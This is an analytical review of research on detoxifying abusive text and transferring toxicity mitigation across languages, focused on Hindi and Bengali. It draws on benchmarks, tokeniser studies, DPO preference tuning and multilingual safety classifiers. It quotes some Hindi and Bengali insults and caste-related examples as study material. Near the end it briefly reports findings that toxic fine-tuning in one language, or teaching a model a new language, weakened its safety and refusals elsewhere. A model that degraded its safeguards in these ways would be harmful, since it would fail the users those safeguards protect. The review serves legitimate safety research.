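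The correlation can't show how much of the gap comes from tokenisation, because the languages with the highest ratios also have less training text. Tokens per byte is also an odd measure, because a Hindi character takes three bytes, which makes Hindi look efficient. On Shravan's figures for his own tokeniser, Hindi has about 0.13 tokens per byte and English about 0.25, even though Hindi needs more tokens to express the same content.

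Some of the lost accuracy also comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the expected spelling, and Bengali has several ways to spell many foreign names. When Datta and colleagues checked 50 Bengali answers about official languages by hand, the automatic scoring was right for 78% of them, compared with 100% in English.

The two Llama models are more informative because they share a tokeniser. On the science and maths questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56% in English and 35% in Bengali, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 74% and 64%. The gap fell from 21 points to 10, although the tokeniser split the Bengali text the same way for both models. A larger model can apparently overcome much of whatever harm the splitting does, at least on multiple-choice questions.

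### Three generations of Llama

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three generations of Llama on the same pairs. The table shows their usual three-score average.

| Fine-tuned model | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 73.4 | 62.4 | 48.8 | 70.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.6 | 70.6 | 59.9 |
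| Llama-3-8B | 73.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 66.1 |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the sentiment average stayed the same in English but rose by 5.0 points in Hindi and 11.2 in Bengali. Meta had increased the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, so a better tokeniser could explain why only Hindi and Bengali gained. But Meta had also increased the training text from about 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, which could have had the same effect.

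The step from the first Llama to Llama 2 is easier to interpret, because Meta kept the tokeniser and doubled the training text for the 7-billion-parameter model. The Bengali average rose by 4.8 points and the Hindi average by 2.7, again with almost no change in English. Llama 3 increased the training text from 2 to 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly three more doublings. If each had helped Bengali as much as the first, more text alone would account for the whole improvement in Llama 3. This estimate is rough, because Meta also changed the mix and quality of the text.

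Llama 3's new tokeniser may not have helped Bengali much. Shravan lists Llama 3.1, which has the same tokeniser, among the models that still break most Indian scripts into bytes, though he doesn't say whether Bengali is one of those scripts.

GPT-3.5 is further evidence that a model can perform well despite a poor tokeniser. Prompted with a few examples, it had the highest Bengali average in the study, 65.7, even though its tokeniser produces about eight tokens per Bengali word. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or training data, so it isn't clear what made up for the tokeniser.

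### Experiments that change the tokeniser

Hossain and Kabir came closest to separating the effect of the tokeniser from that of the amount of training data. They trained four versions of a small model with about 135 million parameters, pairing a multilingual tokeniser or one built for Bengali with 27.5 or 52 gigabytes of Bengali text. They fine-tuned each version on seven tasks, such as classifying sentiment, finding names and recognising ungrammatical sentences. The table shows each version's average score out of 100, with the first cell calculated from the differences they report.

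| Bengali training text | Multilingual tokeniser | Bengali tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 GB | 82.72 | 88.10 |
| 52 GB | 83.21 | 89.51 |

Switching from the multilingual tokeniser to the Bengali one added 5.84 points on average, while nearly doubling the text added 0.95. The extra text helped more with the Bengali tokeniser (1.41 points) than with the multilingual one (0.49). The model also beat the multilingual version when it used a Bengali tokeniser built by other researchers instead of Hossain and Kabir's own, scoring 86.74 on the larger collection, 3.53 points higher.

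This is good evidence that a poor tokeniser can limit a small Bengali model's performance. It doesn't show that tokenisation generally matters more than the amount of data, because the experiment only doubled the Bengali text, while the English collection that Roy and Roy compared with a Bengali one was 67 times as large. Part of the tokeniser's effect may also come from extra text. A Bengali tokeniser fits more words into the same number of tokens, so a model trained for the same number of steps is trained on more Bengali text.

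Results from other experiments are mixed. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) cites several studies in which models with more compact tokenisers performed better, and a controlled English study that found no relationship between compactness and performance. Rana and colleagues designed a tokeniser for 22 Indian languages that can also store common phrases as single tokens. It averages 1.23 tokens per word in Hindi and 1.74 in Bengali, compared with 1.83 and 2.93 for Llama 4's tokeniser. They report that text generation was 44% faster with their tokeniser than with Llama 4's, but that scores on English and Indian-language benchmarks were only comparable. If long token sequences were a major cause of poor performance, the scores should have risen too.

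This result may differ from Hossain and Kabir's because they started with a weaker tokeniser and smaller models. Their multilingual tokeniser broke up 75% of Bengali words, and their small models had little capacity to recombine the pieces. Llama 4's tokeniser is already much better than GPT-4's was, so there was less to gain. More compact tokenisers may now bring little further improvement for Hindi and Bengali. Shravan adapted GPT-4o's tokeniser by removing scripts such as Chinese and Arabic and adding Indian words and word parts. This reduced Odia from 6.79 tokens per word to 4.13 but left Hindi at 1.64 and Bengali at 2.33. He didn't train a model with the adapted tokeniser.

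Equal token counts don't guarantee equal results, either. *Lost in Compression* (2026) tested systems that shorten prompts by deleting less important words, which somewhat resembles deleting insults. One system's tokeniser produced between 0.97 and 1.25 times as many tokens as English for each of ten languages, including Hindi. The system still worked less well outside English, so input length couldn't explain the gap.

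### Token counts in the detoxification results

None of these experiments tested detoxification, but the TextDetox 2025 results allow a rough check. MetaDetox used DeepSeek, whose tokeniser uses nearly three times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, yet the LLM judge scored its Hindi rewrites almost as high as the human ones.

Hinglish is an even better check, because it is written in Latin letters and so needs fewer tokens than Hindi. By Arimbur and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 needs 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, but only 1.36 times as many for Hinglish. If token counts were the main obstacle, GPT-4 should have done better in Hinglish than in Hindi, but the judge scored it lower, as it did MetaDetox and GPT-4o-mini. However, the Hinglish sentences may have been harder to rewrite or to judge.

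For Hindi, tokenisation is therefore unlikely to explain much of the remaining gap in strong models. It could still matter for Bengali, especially in small or older models, and may explain part of OPT's failure. To find out, researchers could train two copies of one open model that differ only in their tokeniser. They should also report results separately for insults that the original tokeniser splits into many pieces, because a better tokeniser ought to help most with those.

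## Slurs, mixed languages and implied insults

A model can have an efficient tokeniser and plenty of Hindi in its training data and still fail to recognise Hindi insults. Adding more general text to the training data may not help if that text contains few insults. The simplest remedy is to include a list of toxic words in the prompt. In Hindi, this has done little for models that were already fairly good, perhaps because such lists mostly contain common swear words that these models already recognise. Insults that aren't on any list are harder to handle.

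### Toxic sentences in Hindi and English

In their nine-language study, Dementieva and colleagues used GPT-4 to analyse 1,000 toxic sentences and their human rewrites in each language. GPT-4 rated each text's toxicity, chose words for its tone from a fixed set, and listed its toxic expressions. Native speakers who checked the answers agreed with 98% of them but noticed that GPT-4 overreacted to certain words.

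| GPT-4's toxicity rating | English originals | English rewrites | Hindi originals | Hindi rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 52% | 6% | 76% | 22% |
| Medium | 38% | 51% | 18% | 63% |
| Low | 10% | 43% | 6% | 15% |

GPT-4 rated more of the Hindi originals than the English ones as highly toxic, and it detected more remaining toxicity in the Hindi rewrites. "Frustrated" was among its most common descriptions of tone in English, while "insulting" and "accusatory" were more typical of Hindi. The most frequent toxic words in English include two swear words that can express annoyance at anything, whereas most of the top five in Hindi are insulting names for a person, such as "pimp", "bastard" and "pig".

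These differences may come as much from the datasets as from the languages. The Hindi sentences come from Indian social media and the English ones from a Jigsaw collection of comments. Different people also checked GPT-4's answers in each language, so a "high" rating may not mean the same thing in both.

The published Hindi pairs illustrate what a rewriter has to know. In one, the writer says that Dhoni is better than Kohli (both are cricketers) and calls the reader a whore mid-sentence. The annotator deleted only that word. Another sentence, which says that nobody made a sound, uses an obscene phrase about somebody's sister to mean "person". Deleting the whole phrase leaves correct Hindi, but deleting only the obscene noun leaves the word for "sister" behind and breaks the grammar. In a third pair, "We are not dogs that lick spit like you" became "We don't flatter anyone like you". Deleting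 only "dogs" would keep the insult that the reader licks spit. The human rewrite still keeps the familiar तेरी ("your") instead of a polite form.

### Prompts based on the type of insult

Dementieva and colleagues used these descriptions to form three groups of sentences, and their chain-of-thought prompt, which takes a model through intermediate steps before it answers, includes a worked example for each group. In English, vulgar and hostile sentences mostly needed words removed, condescending or derogatory ones needed more rephrasing, and casual or playful ones needed only a small adjustment, such as adding a polite expression.

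This prompt raised the joint score in Hindi and lowered it in English. The separate scores suggest why.

| Rewrites | Style accuracy | Content similarity | ChrF1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, few-shot | 0.807 | 0.865 | 0.661 | 0.475 |
| English, chain-of-thought | 0.985 | 0.682 | 0.454 | 0.326 |
| English, human | 0.864 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.711 |
| Hindi, few-shot | 0.476 | 0.786 | 0.509 | 0.194 |
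| Hindi, chain-of-thought | 0.611 | 0.745 | 0.533 | 0.251 |
| Hindi, human | 0.367 | 0.814 | 1.000 | 0.298 |

In both English and Hindi, GPT-4 removed more of the content that the classifier labels toxic. It lost a good deal of meaning in English, where its style accuracy was already high, but little in Hindi, where it also moved slightly closer to the annotators' wording.

Dementieva and colleagues say their method accounted for cultural specifics, but the published prompt describes the groups in general English terms, such as "Offensive, Hostile and Vulgar". Any knowledge of Hindi insults it added must have come from the worked example. The Hindi gain may reflect heavier editing, which this classifier scores highly. It gave GPT-4's outputs a much higher style score than the human rewrites, and nobody asked Hindi speakers whether they agreed with those scores.

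### Lists of toxic words in the prompt

El Attar and colleagues tested a more direct way to supply the missing knowledge. Their software checks the words of each sentence against a list of toxic expressions in that language and adds any matches to the prompt, with an instruction to remove them but keep the meaning and style. They tried this with the two GPT models and also fine-tuned two open multilingual models, mT5 and Aya-101. The training data had about 20,000 English pairs, about 12,600 Russian pairs, and 400 in each of seven other languages, including Hindi. They trained each model once with the plain instruction and once with the lists. They fine-tuned Aya-101 both by updating all its weights and by training only a small set of added weights.

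The table shows J without and with the lists. The training languages for the fine-tuned models included Hindi but not Hinglish or French.

| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish | French | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.23 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.28 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.33 → 0.41 |
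| mT5, fine-tuned | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.35 |
| Aya-101, added weights | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.42 → 0.45 |
| Aya-101, fully fine-tuned | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

The lists raised the average for every model, but in Hindi they helped mainly the weaker ones, and the better version of Aya-101 lost 0.02. Across all languages, that version gained an average of 0.02 in the nine training languages and 0.03 in the other six, so the benefit carried over to new languages. It scored higher in French than in English, though it had no French detoxification pairs to learn from.

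El Attar and colleagues suggest that models don't reliably know which words are toxic, because developers filter such text out of the training data. GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores suggest that the instruction to keep the meaning also mattered. With the lists, its average style accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74, while its similarity rose from 0.74 to 0.85. The new prompt seems to have made the model edit less, but one would expect it to edit more if it had been missing insults before.

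The length of the Hindi list, 133 entries, doesn't explain the small gain. GPT-4.1-mini improved most in Arabic, German and Japanese, whose lists have 430, 247 and 328 entries, and much less in Russian, whose list has 141,000. According to El Attar and colleagues, a few very common swear words account for most of the matches. Part of the problem in Hindi may be that the software misses some forms of the listed words. It handled changing word endings in Russian, Ukrainian and French, but the paper mentions no such rule for Hindi, where कुत्ता ("dog") becomes कुत्ते in the plural.

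El Attar and colleagues used a newer toxicity classifier than the 2024 competition did, so the competition's score of 0.298 for human rewrites in Hindi isn't a reliable upper limit for their results.

### When deleting or swapping words works

A word list can also be used without a language model, by simply deleting the listed words. In the nine-language study, this deletion baseline raised style accuracy from 0.090 to 0.662 in English but only from 0.051 to 0.146 in Hindi. It closed about three-quarters of the gap to the human rewrites in English and less than a third in Hindi. In tests by Mohsin and colleagues, deletion also raised style accuracy only slightly in Bengali. Yet the human raters in TextDetox 2024 rated deletion higher in Hindi than in English. A short list leaves many sentences unchanged, so they keep their full meaning.

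Deletion works when a word adds nothing to the sentence, appears in a form that is on the list and is offensive wherever it occurs. The insult in the cricket example meets all three conditions. "Pig" does not, because a program that deletes it everywhere will also damage a sentence about a farm. Swapping has the same weakness and also needs a neutral word that fits every use.

*Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (Agbeyangi, 2026) combines both ideas in a system that runs on an ordinary laptop. These two African languages have even less detoxification data than Hindi, and native speakers helped prepare 178 sentence pairs in each. A simple classifier first decides whether a sentence is toxic. If the sentence is in the collection, the system returns the stored rewrite. Otherwise, it swaps listed words for neutral ones.

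Agbeyangi reports that the system detoxified every toxic sentence it detected and left all clean sentences unchanged. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the classifier's results. In three of five test rounds, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 to 16 clean isiXhosa sentences. Its average accuracy was 63% in isiXhosa and 83% in Yorùbá. The paper also has no separate score for sentences outside the collection, which are the only ones that test word swapping.

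Some of the stored rewrites are polite but change the message completely. The Yorùbá for "There is no hope for you" becomes "There is hope for you if you work hard", and an isiXhosa threat to hurt someone becomes a statement that the speaker feels hurt. A Bengali team could collect 178 pairs quickly, but stored rewrites help only with phrases that people repeat word for word.

### Insults with no toxic word

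Mohsin and colleagues give the example of a Bengali comment that certain people should go to the mental hospital in Pabna, a city in Bangladesh. The hospital is well known, and saying that someone should go there is a way of calling them mad. The comment contains no toxic words, so deleting words on a toxic word list would leave it unchanged, and a doctor could use almost the same sentence as sincere advice. To detect the insult, a model has to link Pabna with madness and distinguish the comment from advice.

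It then has to choose a neutral version. Gemini's version calls their thinking illogical, which keeps the low opinion of their reasoning but drops the suggestion of mental illness. Readers may disagree about whether this is a fair paraphrase, since some may think that suggestion was the main point. Automatic scores can't settle the question. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics often miss implied abuse, especially in Bengali.

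The TextDetox data largely avoids this problem because the organisers chose sentences with vulgar wording. El Attar and colleagues note the same limit in their own work, and add that some sexual abuse stays abusive however politely a system words it. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a system that beat human rewrites on several benchmarks but handled implied toxicity poorly. The paper attributes this to a lack of such examples in the training data, and notes that human annotators sometimes can't identify the harm either. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence that a model could handle the Pabna comment.

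### Hindi and Bengali in Latin letters

A word list can miss even a common swear word if people spell it in many ways. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of mixed Hindi-English social media in which 93% of native Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin script and only 3% in Devanagari. The figure is old, but people still type both Hindi and Bengali this way, and neither has a fixed Latin spelling. People can write the Hindi बेवकूफ ("idiot") with *w* or *v*, with or without an *a* in the middle, and with *oo* or *u*. Those choices alone give eight spellings, from *bewakoof* to *bevkuf*, while the entire Hinglish list that El Attar and colleagues used has 209 entries.

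Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) found in *BanglaShield* that language models, too, missed more harmful Bengali requests when they were written in Latin letters. A system could first convert the text into its usual script, where lists and classifiers work better. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* offers 1.8 million Hindi and 975,000 Bengali examples for training such converters. But a detoxifier would then have to convert its rewrite back into Latin letters, using a spelling the writer might use.

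Models don't always write mixed language as people do. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators found one model's Hindi-English output fluent, but much of it contained Devanagari, which is unusual in casual messages. They saw no consistent pattern in Bengali-English and often found the Bengali bookish. Dang and D'Elia's training data filters, which included one against Devanagari in Hinglish, removed about half of the Hinglish pairs and none of the Hindi ones.

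Hinglish has a test set for detoxification, but romanised Bengali doesn't appear to have one, so nobody can say how much worse models handle Bengali insults written in Latin script than those in Bengali script.

### Caste and religious slurs

How offensive some words are depends on who says them and about whom. A caste's name can be a plain description on an official form but an insult when someone uses it to put down a stranger. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) examines the stigma behind such names and describes a language model that filled a blank in a sentence with the name of a Dalit caste, one long treated as untouchable, because it associated the caste with "unclean" work.

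A word list can't handle a caste name that is also used as an insult well. Deleting every listed name would remove it from a Dalit writer's own account of discrimination, but leaving it off the list lets the insult through. Replacing it with the broader term "Dalit" might suit one sentence but extend the insult to more people in another.

A system can also replace a slur for a religious group with the group's ordinary name but leave a hateful claim about the group intact. In one of the German pairs that El Attar and colleagues reproduce, the original uses a racial slur to say that there isn't a single Black person in sight, and the rewrite changes only the slur. Whether the rewritten remark is harmless depends on why the writer made it.

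*BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language data, lists collections of caste-based hate speech and of Hindi hate speech labelled by target. Researchers built these collections for detection but could also draw test sentences for rewriting from them. The published TextDetox scores and those of Mohsin and colleagues don't separate caste or religious slurs from other abuse, so readers can't tell from them how well any system handles such slurs.

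### What a rewrite can erase

A system that detects more insults may also remove more than it should. Dan and colleagues warn that detoxification can suppress dialect, identity terms, legitimate emotion and slurs that a group has reclaimed. They expect the risk to be greater in languages with less data, where a model may default to generic, formal or English-like wording. Much of the research they cite concerns model detoxification, such as filtering training data or steering a model's output, so it is only indirect evidence about rewriting.

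Even careful human rewrites soften what people say. For TextDetox 2025, Dementieva and colleagues report that a language model compared 600 French rewrites with their originals. It found a slight change of tone in 61.6% and reduced emotional intensity in another 24.3%. Only 10.8% had entirely the same content. The reduced intensity counted as a success there, but when someone is complaining about police violence or caste discrimination, the anger may be part of the message.

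This also makes it harder to interpret the earlier finding that GPT-4 rated 22% of human rewrites in Hindi as still highly toxic. The annotators may have left in some abuse, or kept accusations that GPT-4 misclassified as abuse. A system designed to score well on the classifier would remove both. Models tend to use bookish phrasing in Bengali, so a rewrite could keep every fact but no longer sound like its author.

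Clear instructions can reduce the damage. The Tatar annotators for TextDetox 2025 had to keep the writer's choice of Russian or Tatar letters, and those who corrected the Hebrew rewrites had to avoid softening them too much. Similar instructions could cover romanised Bengali, regional words and caste names. Both the nine-language study and El Attar and colleagues recommend offering rewrites as suggestions instead of imposing them. A writer could then reject a version that had lost their dialect or anger, but someone who meant the insult could also reject the rewrite.

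## Whether other safety measures transfer from English

Besides rewriting abusive posts, a system can reply to them or flag them, and developers can train a model to produce less abuse itself. Researchers have tested some of these measures in Hindi, Bengali and related languages, and the results help show which skills carry over between languages. However, a model that becomes less toxic in Hindi after training in English hasn't necessarily learned to rewrite a Hindi insult.

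### Sentiment transfer in eight Indian languages

Sentiment transfer is the closest of these tasks to detoxification, and GPT-3.5 did worse at it in Bengali than in Hindi in the 2024 comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text Style Transfer*, studied the same task in Hindi, Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi, Odia, Magahi, Telugu and Malayalam. Bengali isn't on the list because it was the subject of their earlier work. For each language they built a dataset of 1,000 positive sentences and 1,000 matching negative ones, and compared several kinds of training:

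- Parallel training uses the matched pairs.
- Non-parallel training uses positive and negative sentences without matching them. The most effective method of this kind was masked style filling, which hides the words that carry the sentiment and fills the gaps with words of the opposite sentiment.
- Cross-lingual training uses data in one language to improve results in another.
- Shared training teaches one model several languages together.

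Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that parallel data matters, but cross-lingual and shared training show promise. They recommend choosing a method to suit the language and the task. Their findings make it worth trying a Bengali detoxification model trained on the existing Hindi pairs and a smaller number of Bengali ones.

Masked style filling is less likely to carry over to detoxification. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" completes a sentiment task, but a detoxifier has to find a neutral word for the same person or thing. The word-swapping system condBERT did worst in Mohsin and colleagues' Bengali tests.

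### Replies to abuse in Hindi and Bengali

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges an abusive message and leaves the message in place. Language models can draft such replies for volunteers to edit. *Low-Resource Counterspeech Generation for Indic Languages* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 5,062 abusive messages paired with replies, 2,602 in Hindi and 2,460 in Bengali. Bengali therefore has almost as much data as Hindi for this task, but it has no human-written pairs for detoxification.

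The study tested GPT-2, mT5, BLOOM and ChatGPT, among other models. Training in the target language worked best, and transfer worked better between languages of the same family. Hindi and Bengali both belong to the Indo-Aryan branch, so Hindi data should be more useful for Bengali than data in an unrelated language such as Tamil. These results are the most direct support for transfer between the two languages on abusive text, but they also support collecting Bengali data.

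Counterspeech is easier than rewriting in one respect, because a reply doesn't have to keep the meaning of the original. A general request not to insult people for their religion could serve as a reply to thousands of posts, and a model could learn it in one language and produce it in another. Counterspeech can also respond to messages that consist entirely of an insult, which the TextDetox organisers left out.

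Researchers could also use the Bengali half of the benchmark to help build the missing detoxification test. If each pair has a different abusive post, the test would have about 600 sentences, the size of a TextDetox test set, even if Bengali speakers could rewrite only a quarter of the posts.

### Preference tuning with English data

The best-known evidence for transfer from English concerns model detoxification. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual or mainly English models on 24,576 English prompts. Each prompt came with a toxic continuation and a non-toxic one, and the training taught the model to favour the non-toxic one. They used a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

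loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the non-toxic continuation and y⁻ the toxic one. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ the probability under the original model. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 for the two smallest models, scales the difference. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the non-toxic continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls to 0.63. The formula doesn't require the continuation to agree with the prompt or preserve its meaning.

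Li and colleagues tested the models with about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, with versions in 17 languages. They generated 25 short continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective API. The toxicity probability in the table is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. The last column gives the proportion of distinct words, a measure of variety. All figures are averages over the 17 languages.

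| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.520 → 0.487 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.518 → 0.522 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.513 → 0.520 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.569 → 0.530 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.527 → 0.475 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.509 → 0.428 |

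If every prompt were equally risky, the 46.8% figure would mean that about 2.5% of mGPT's single continuations were toxic, and 3.9% would mean about 0.16%. The true shares are higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but 46.8% still doesn't mean that nearly half of mGPT's outputs were toxic. The drop is large on every measure in the paper.

The four larger models improved less, probably because the team trained only a small set of added weights, less than 2% of the total, to save memory. The smaller BLOOM also remained more toxic when the team trained it this way than when they trained all its weights.

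In mGPT, toxicity fell less in Hindi, Korean and Czech than in the other languages tested. Li and colleagues didn't test Bengali because they chose only languages that Perspective API supports. Nobody will be able to repeat the measurement exactly once that service closes.

### Why English training affected other languages

Li and colleagues explain the transfer by neurons that respond to toxic text in several languages at once. mGPT has 196,608 neurons in the part of the model they studied. Each neuron has a key vector (k), which determines what kind of text activates it, and a value vector (v), which determines what words it makes more likely. Each layer adds up the contributions of its neurons:

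output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = f(kⱼ · x)

In this formula, x is the model's internal representation of the text so far, f is a fixed function and aⱼ is the activation of neuron j. If one neuron promotes toxic words in many languages, training that lowers its activation in English should reduce toxicity in the others too. The team tested this in mGPT in several steps:

1. They trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text inside the model.
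2. They took the 100 value vectors closest to that direction and kept the 36 whose neurons were active after toxic English prompts.
3. They listed the words that each of the 36 promotes. One promotes "porn" and "sex" along with sexual words in Russian, Arabic and Malay.
4. They lowered the activations of these neurons by hand, without any training. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.
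5. They compared the activations before and after preference tuning and found that tuning had reduced them in every language.

The fourth step is the strongest evidence because it lowers toxicity by changing only the 36 neurons. Raising the activations of four of them turned harmless openings such as "I want to" into obscene sentences in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

The explanation is less complete for Hindi. The search began with English comments and prompts, so it couldn't find a neuron that responds only to Hindi insults. None of the 30 words listed for the "porn" neuron are in Hindi. The team assigned no toxic theme to more than a third of the 36 neurons, and one of these mostly promotes single letters. The study didn't measure how far tuning reduced culture-specific abuse, such as the Bengali remark about the mental hospital in Pabna.

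To predict which languages would benefit, the team then gave mGPT a sentence in one language and checked whether the model's internal representation of it was closest to that of the English translation, out of 200 candidates. Languages with higher accuracy on this test had larger reductions in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlations for three other models ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest percentage reductions in mGPT and the least text in its pre-training data. Czech uses the Latin alphabet, so a difference in script can't fully explain the small reductions.

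This fits BLOOM's large lead over OPT in Hindi and Bengali sentiment transfer. It also suggests that researchers could check Bengali with little effort by running the matching test on 200 translated Bengali sentences, without a toxicity classifier. The result would be only a rough forecast, since a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained.

### The cost in fluency and variety

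Preference tuning raised perplexity by between 13% and 37%, depending on the model. Part of this increase may come from the test. About 40% of the prompts contain toxic words, and the most predictable continuation of such a prompt is often toxic too. A model that changes the subject will therefore score as less fluent even if its sentences are well written. Li and colleagues had no human ratings that could separate this effect from a real loss of fluency.

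The proportion of distinct words fell most in Aya-23, by 16%. According to the paper, the loss of variety was greatest in the larger models, but the output of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM became slightly more varied. Training with a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further and raised perplexity more.

The larger BLOOM's scores on three Hindi tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, going from 29.4 to 29.8, 36.4 to 36.5 and 27.6 to 27.5. However, most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 and the model had little ability to lose. The result is only weak evidence that tuning a capable model in English would leave its Hindi intact.

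### Mixed results from supervised fine-tuning

In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), Beniwal, Kim and colleagues also tried to make models less toxic in one language by training them in another. The paper's first version covers 504 configurations in nine languages, including Hindi but not Bengali. It reports weak transfer from English to Hindi and Chinese in some models. The table shows how training in English changed toxicity in Hindi.

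| Model | Change in Hindi toxicity |
|---|---|
| mT5 | 13.38 lower |
| BLOOM | 6.91 lower |
| Aya Expanse | 3.32 lower |
| Aya-23 | 2.65 higher |

Three of the four models became less toxic in Hindi, and BLOOM improved more than the paper's summary of weak transfer would suggest. Aya-23 is the clearest failure, though with hundreds of configurations tested, some small increases in toxicity will be due to chance.

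Aya-23 also appears in the preference-tuning study, where its toxicity probability fell from 56.8% to 23.2%, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. The results may differ because the earlier figure is an average over 17 languages, which can fall by that much even if Hindi barely changes.

The training methods differ too. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good examples. DPO also trains it to make the toxic continuation in each pair less likely relative to the clean one. If toxicity depends on neurons that many languages share, DPO trains the model more directly to reduce their activity. Neither study compares the two methods on the same model and data, so this remains a possible explanation.

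When researchers report a change in toxicity in percentage points, its size depends partly on how toxic the model's output was to begin with. A fall from 50% to 10% is 40 points, while a fall from 5% to 1% is only 4, although both reduce toxicity by four-fifths. A small change in Hindi may therefore mean that transfer failed, or that the model produced little toxic Hindi before the safety measure was applied.

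The way researchers score toxicity can also change the result. Preference tuning reduced mGPT's toxicity probability by 92%, its average toxicity by 77% and the toxicity of its worst continuation by 69%, all measured on the same outputs. If the scorer wrongly flags some clean Hindi sentences, those errors remain after tuning and make the improvement in Hindi look smaller.

Text length also complicates comparisons between languages. Li and colleagues limited each continuation to 20 tokens. With a tokeniser like GPT-4's, that is about 16 English words but only four Hindi ones, so a Hindi continuation has less room to become toxic. The models in the study have different tokenisers, but the same problem will arise wherever Hindi takes many more tokens than English.

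Even a reliable method of reducing toxic output might not work for other aspects of safety. Several studies that Li and colleagues cite found that training models to refuse harmful requests carried over poorly to other languages. Li and colleagues also contrast their success with the limited transfer that Dementieva and colleagues found in 2023. But that study trained models to rewrite toxic text, which is a different task, so the contrast doesn't show that preference tuning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning.

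Damage to a model's safety can also spread between languages. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on a small toxic dataset in one language made it unsafe in others. In another experiment, a model became worse at refusing harmful requests after researchers taught it a new language without using harmful data. A team that adapts a model to Bengali should therefore retest its safety.

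### Safety classifiers in Indian languages

Transfer could also help with the shortage of well-tested toxicity classifiers for Bengali. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to build a safety classifier for 100 languages with training data in only 13, including English, Hindi and Tamil. The classifier labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe, and covers violence, weapons and self-harm as well as hate and abuse.

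They started with XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model behind the toxicity classifiers in the 2024 comparison. They translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages the model covers, averaged its representations of the prompts in each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by the similarity of those averages. They then chose one or two data-rich languages from each group, translated about 30,000 English training examples into them, and trained the classifier on the result.

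Bansal and Mishra also trained separate models on one or two languages to study transfer within the Indic group. The table shows average F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Training language | Test languages | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 15 Indic languages | 85.6 |
| Kannada | 15 Indic languages | 84.8 |
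| Sindhi | 15 Indic languages | 78.0 |
| Assamese | Assamese | 84.7 |
| Hindi | Assamese | 83.9 |
| Sindhi | Sindhi | 85.6 |
| Hindi | Sindhi | 86.1 |
| Hindi | Six Indic languages | 86.3 |
| Chinese | Six Indic languages | 82.7 |
| Hindi and Chinese | Six Indic languages | 87.6 |

The main results give no separate score for Bengali. The most relevant result is for Assamese, which is one of Bengali's closest relatives and uses nearly the same script. On Assamese, a classifier trained only on Hindi scored within a point of one trained on Assamese. On Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi.

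None of these comparisons isolates transfer from English, because the full classifier was also trained on Hindi and Tamil, and the separate models had no English safety examples. The results support using Hindi to cover related languages, but they don't show that English is enough. Still, the Chinese-trained model scored only 3.6 points below the Hindi-trained one in the Indic languages, so much of what these classifiers learn seems to apply to unrelated languages too.

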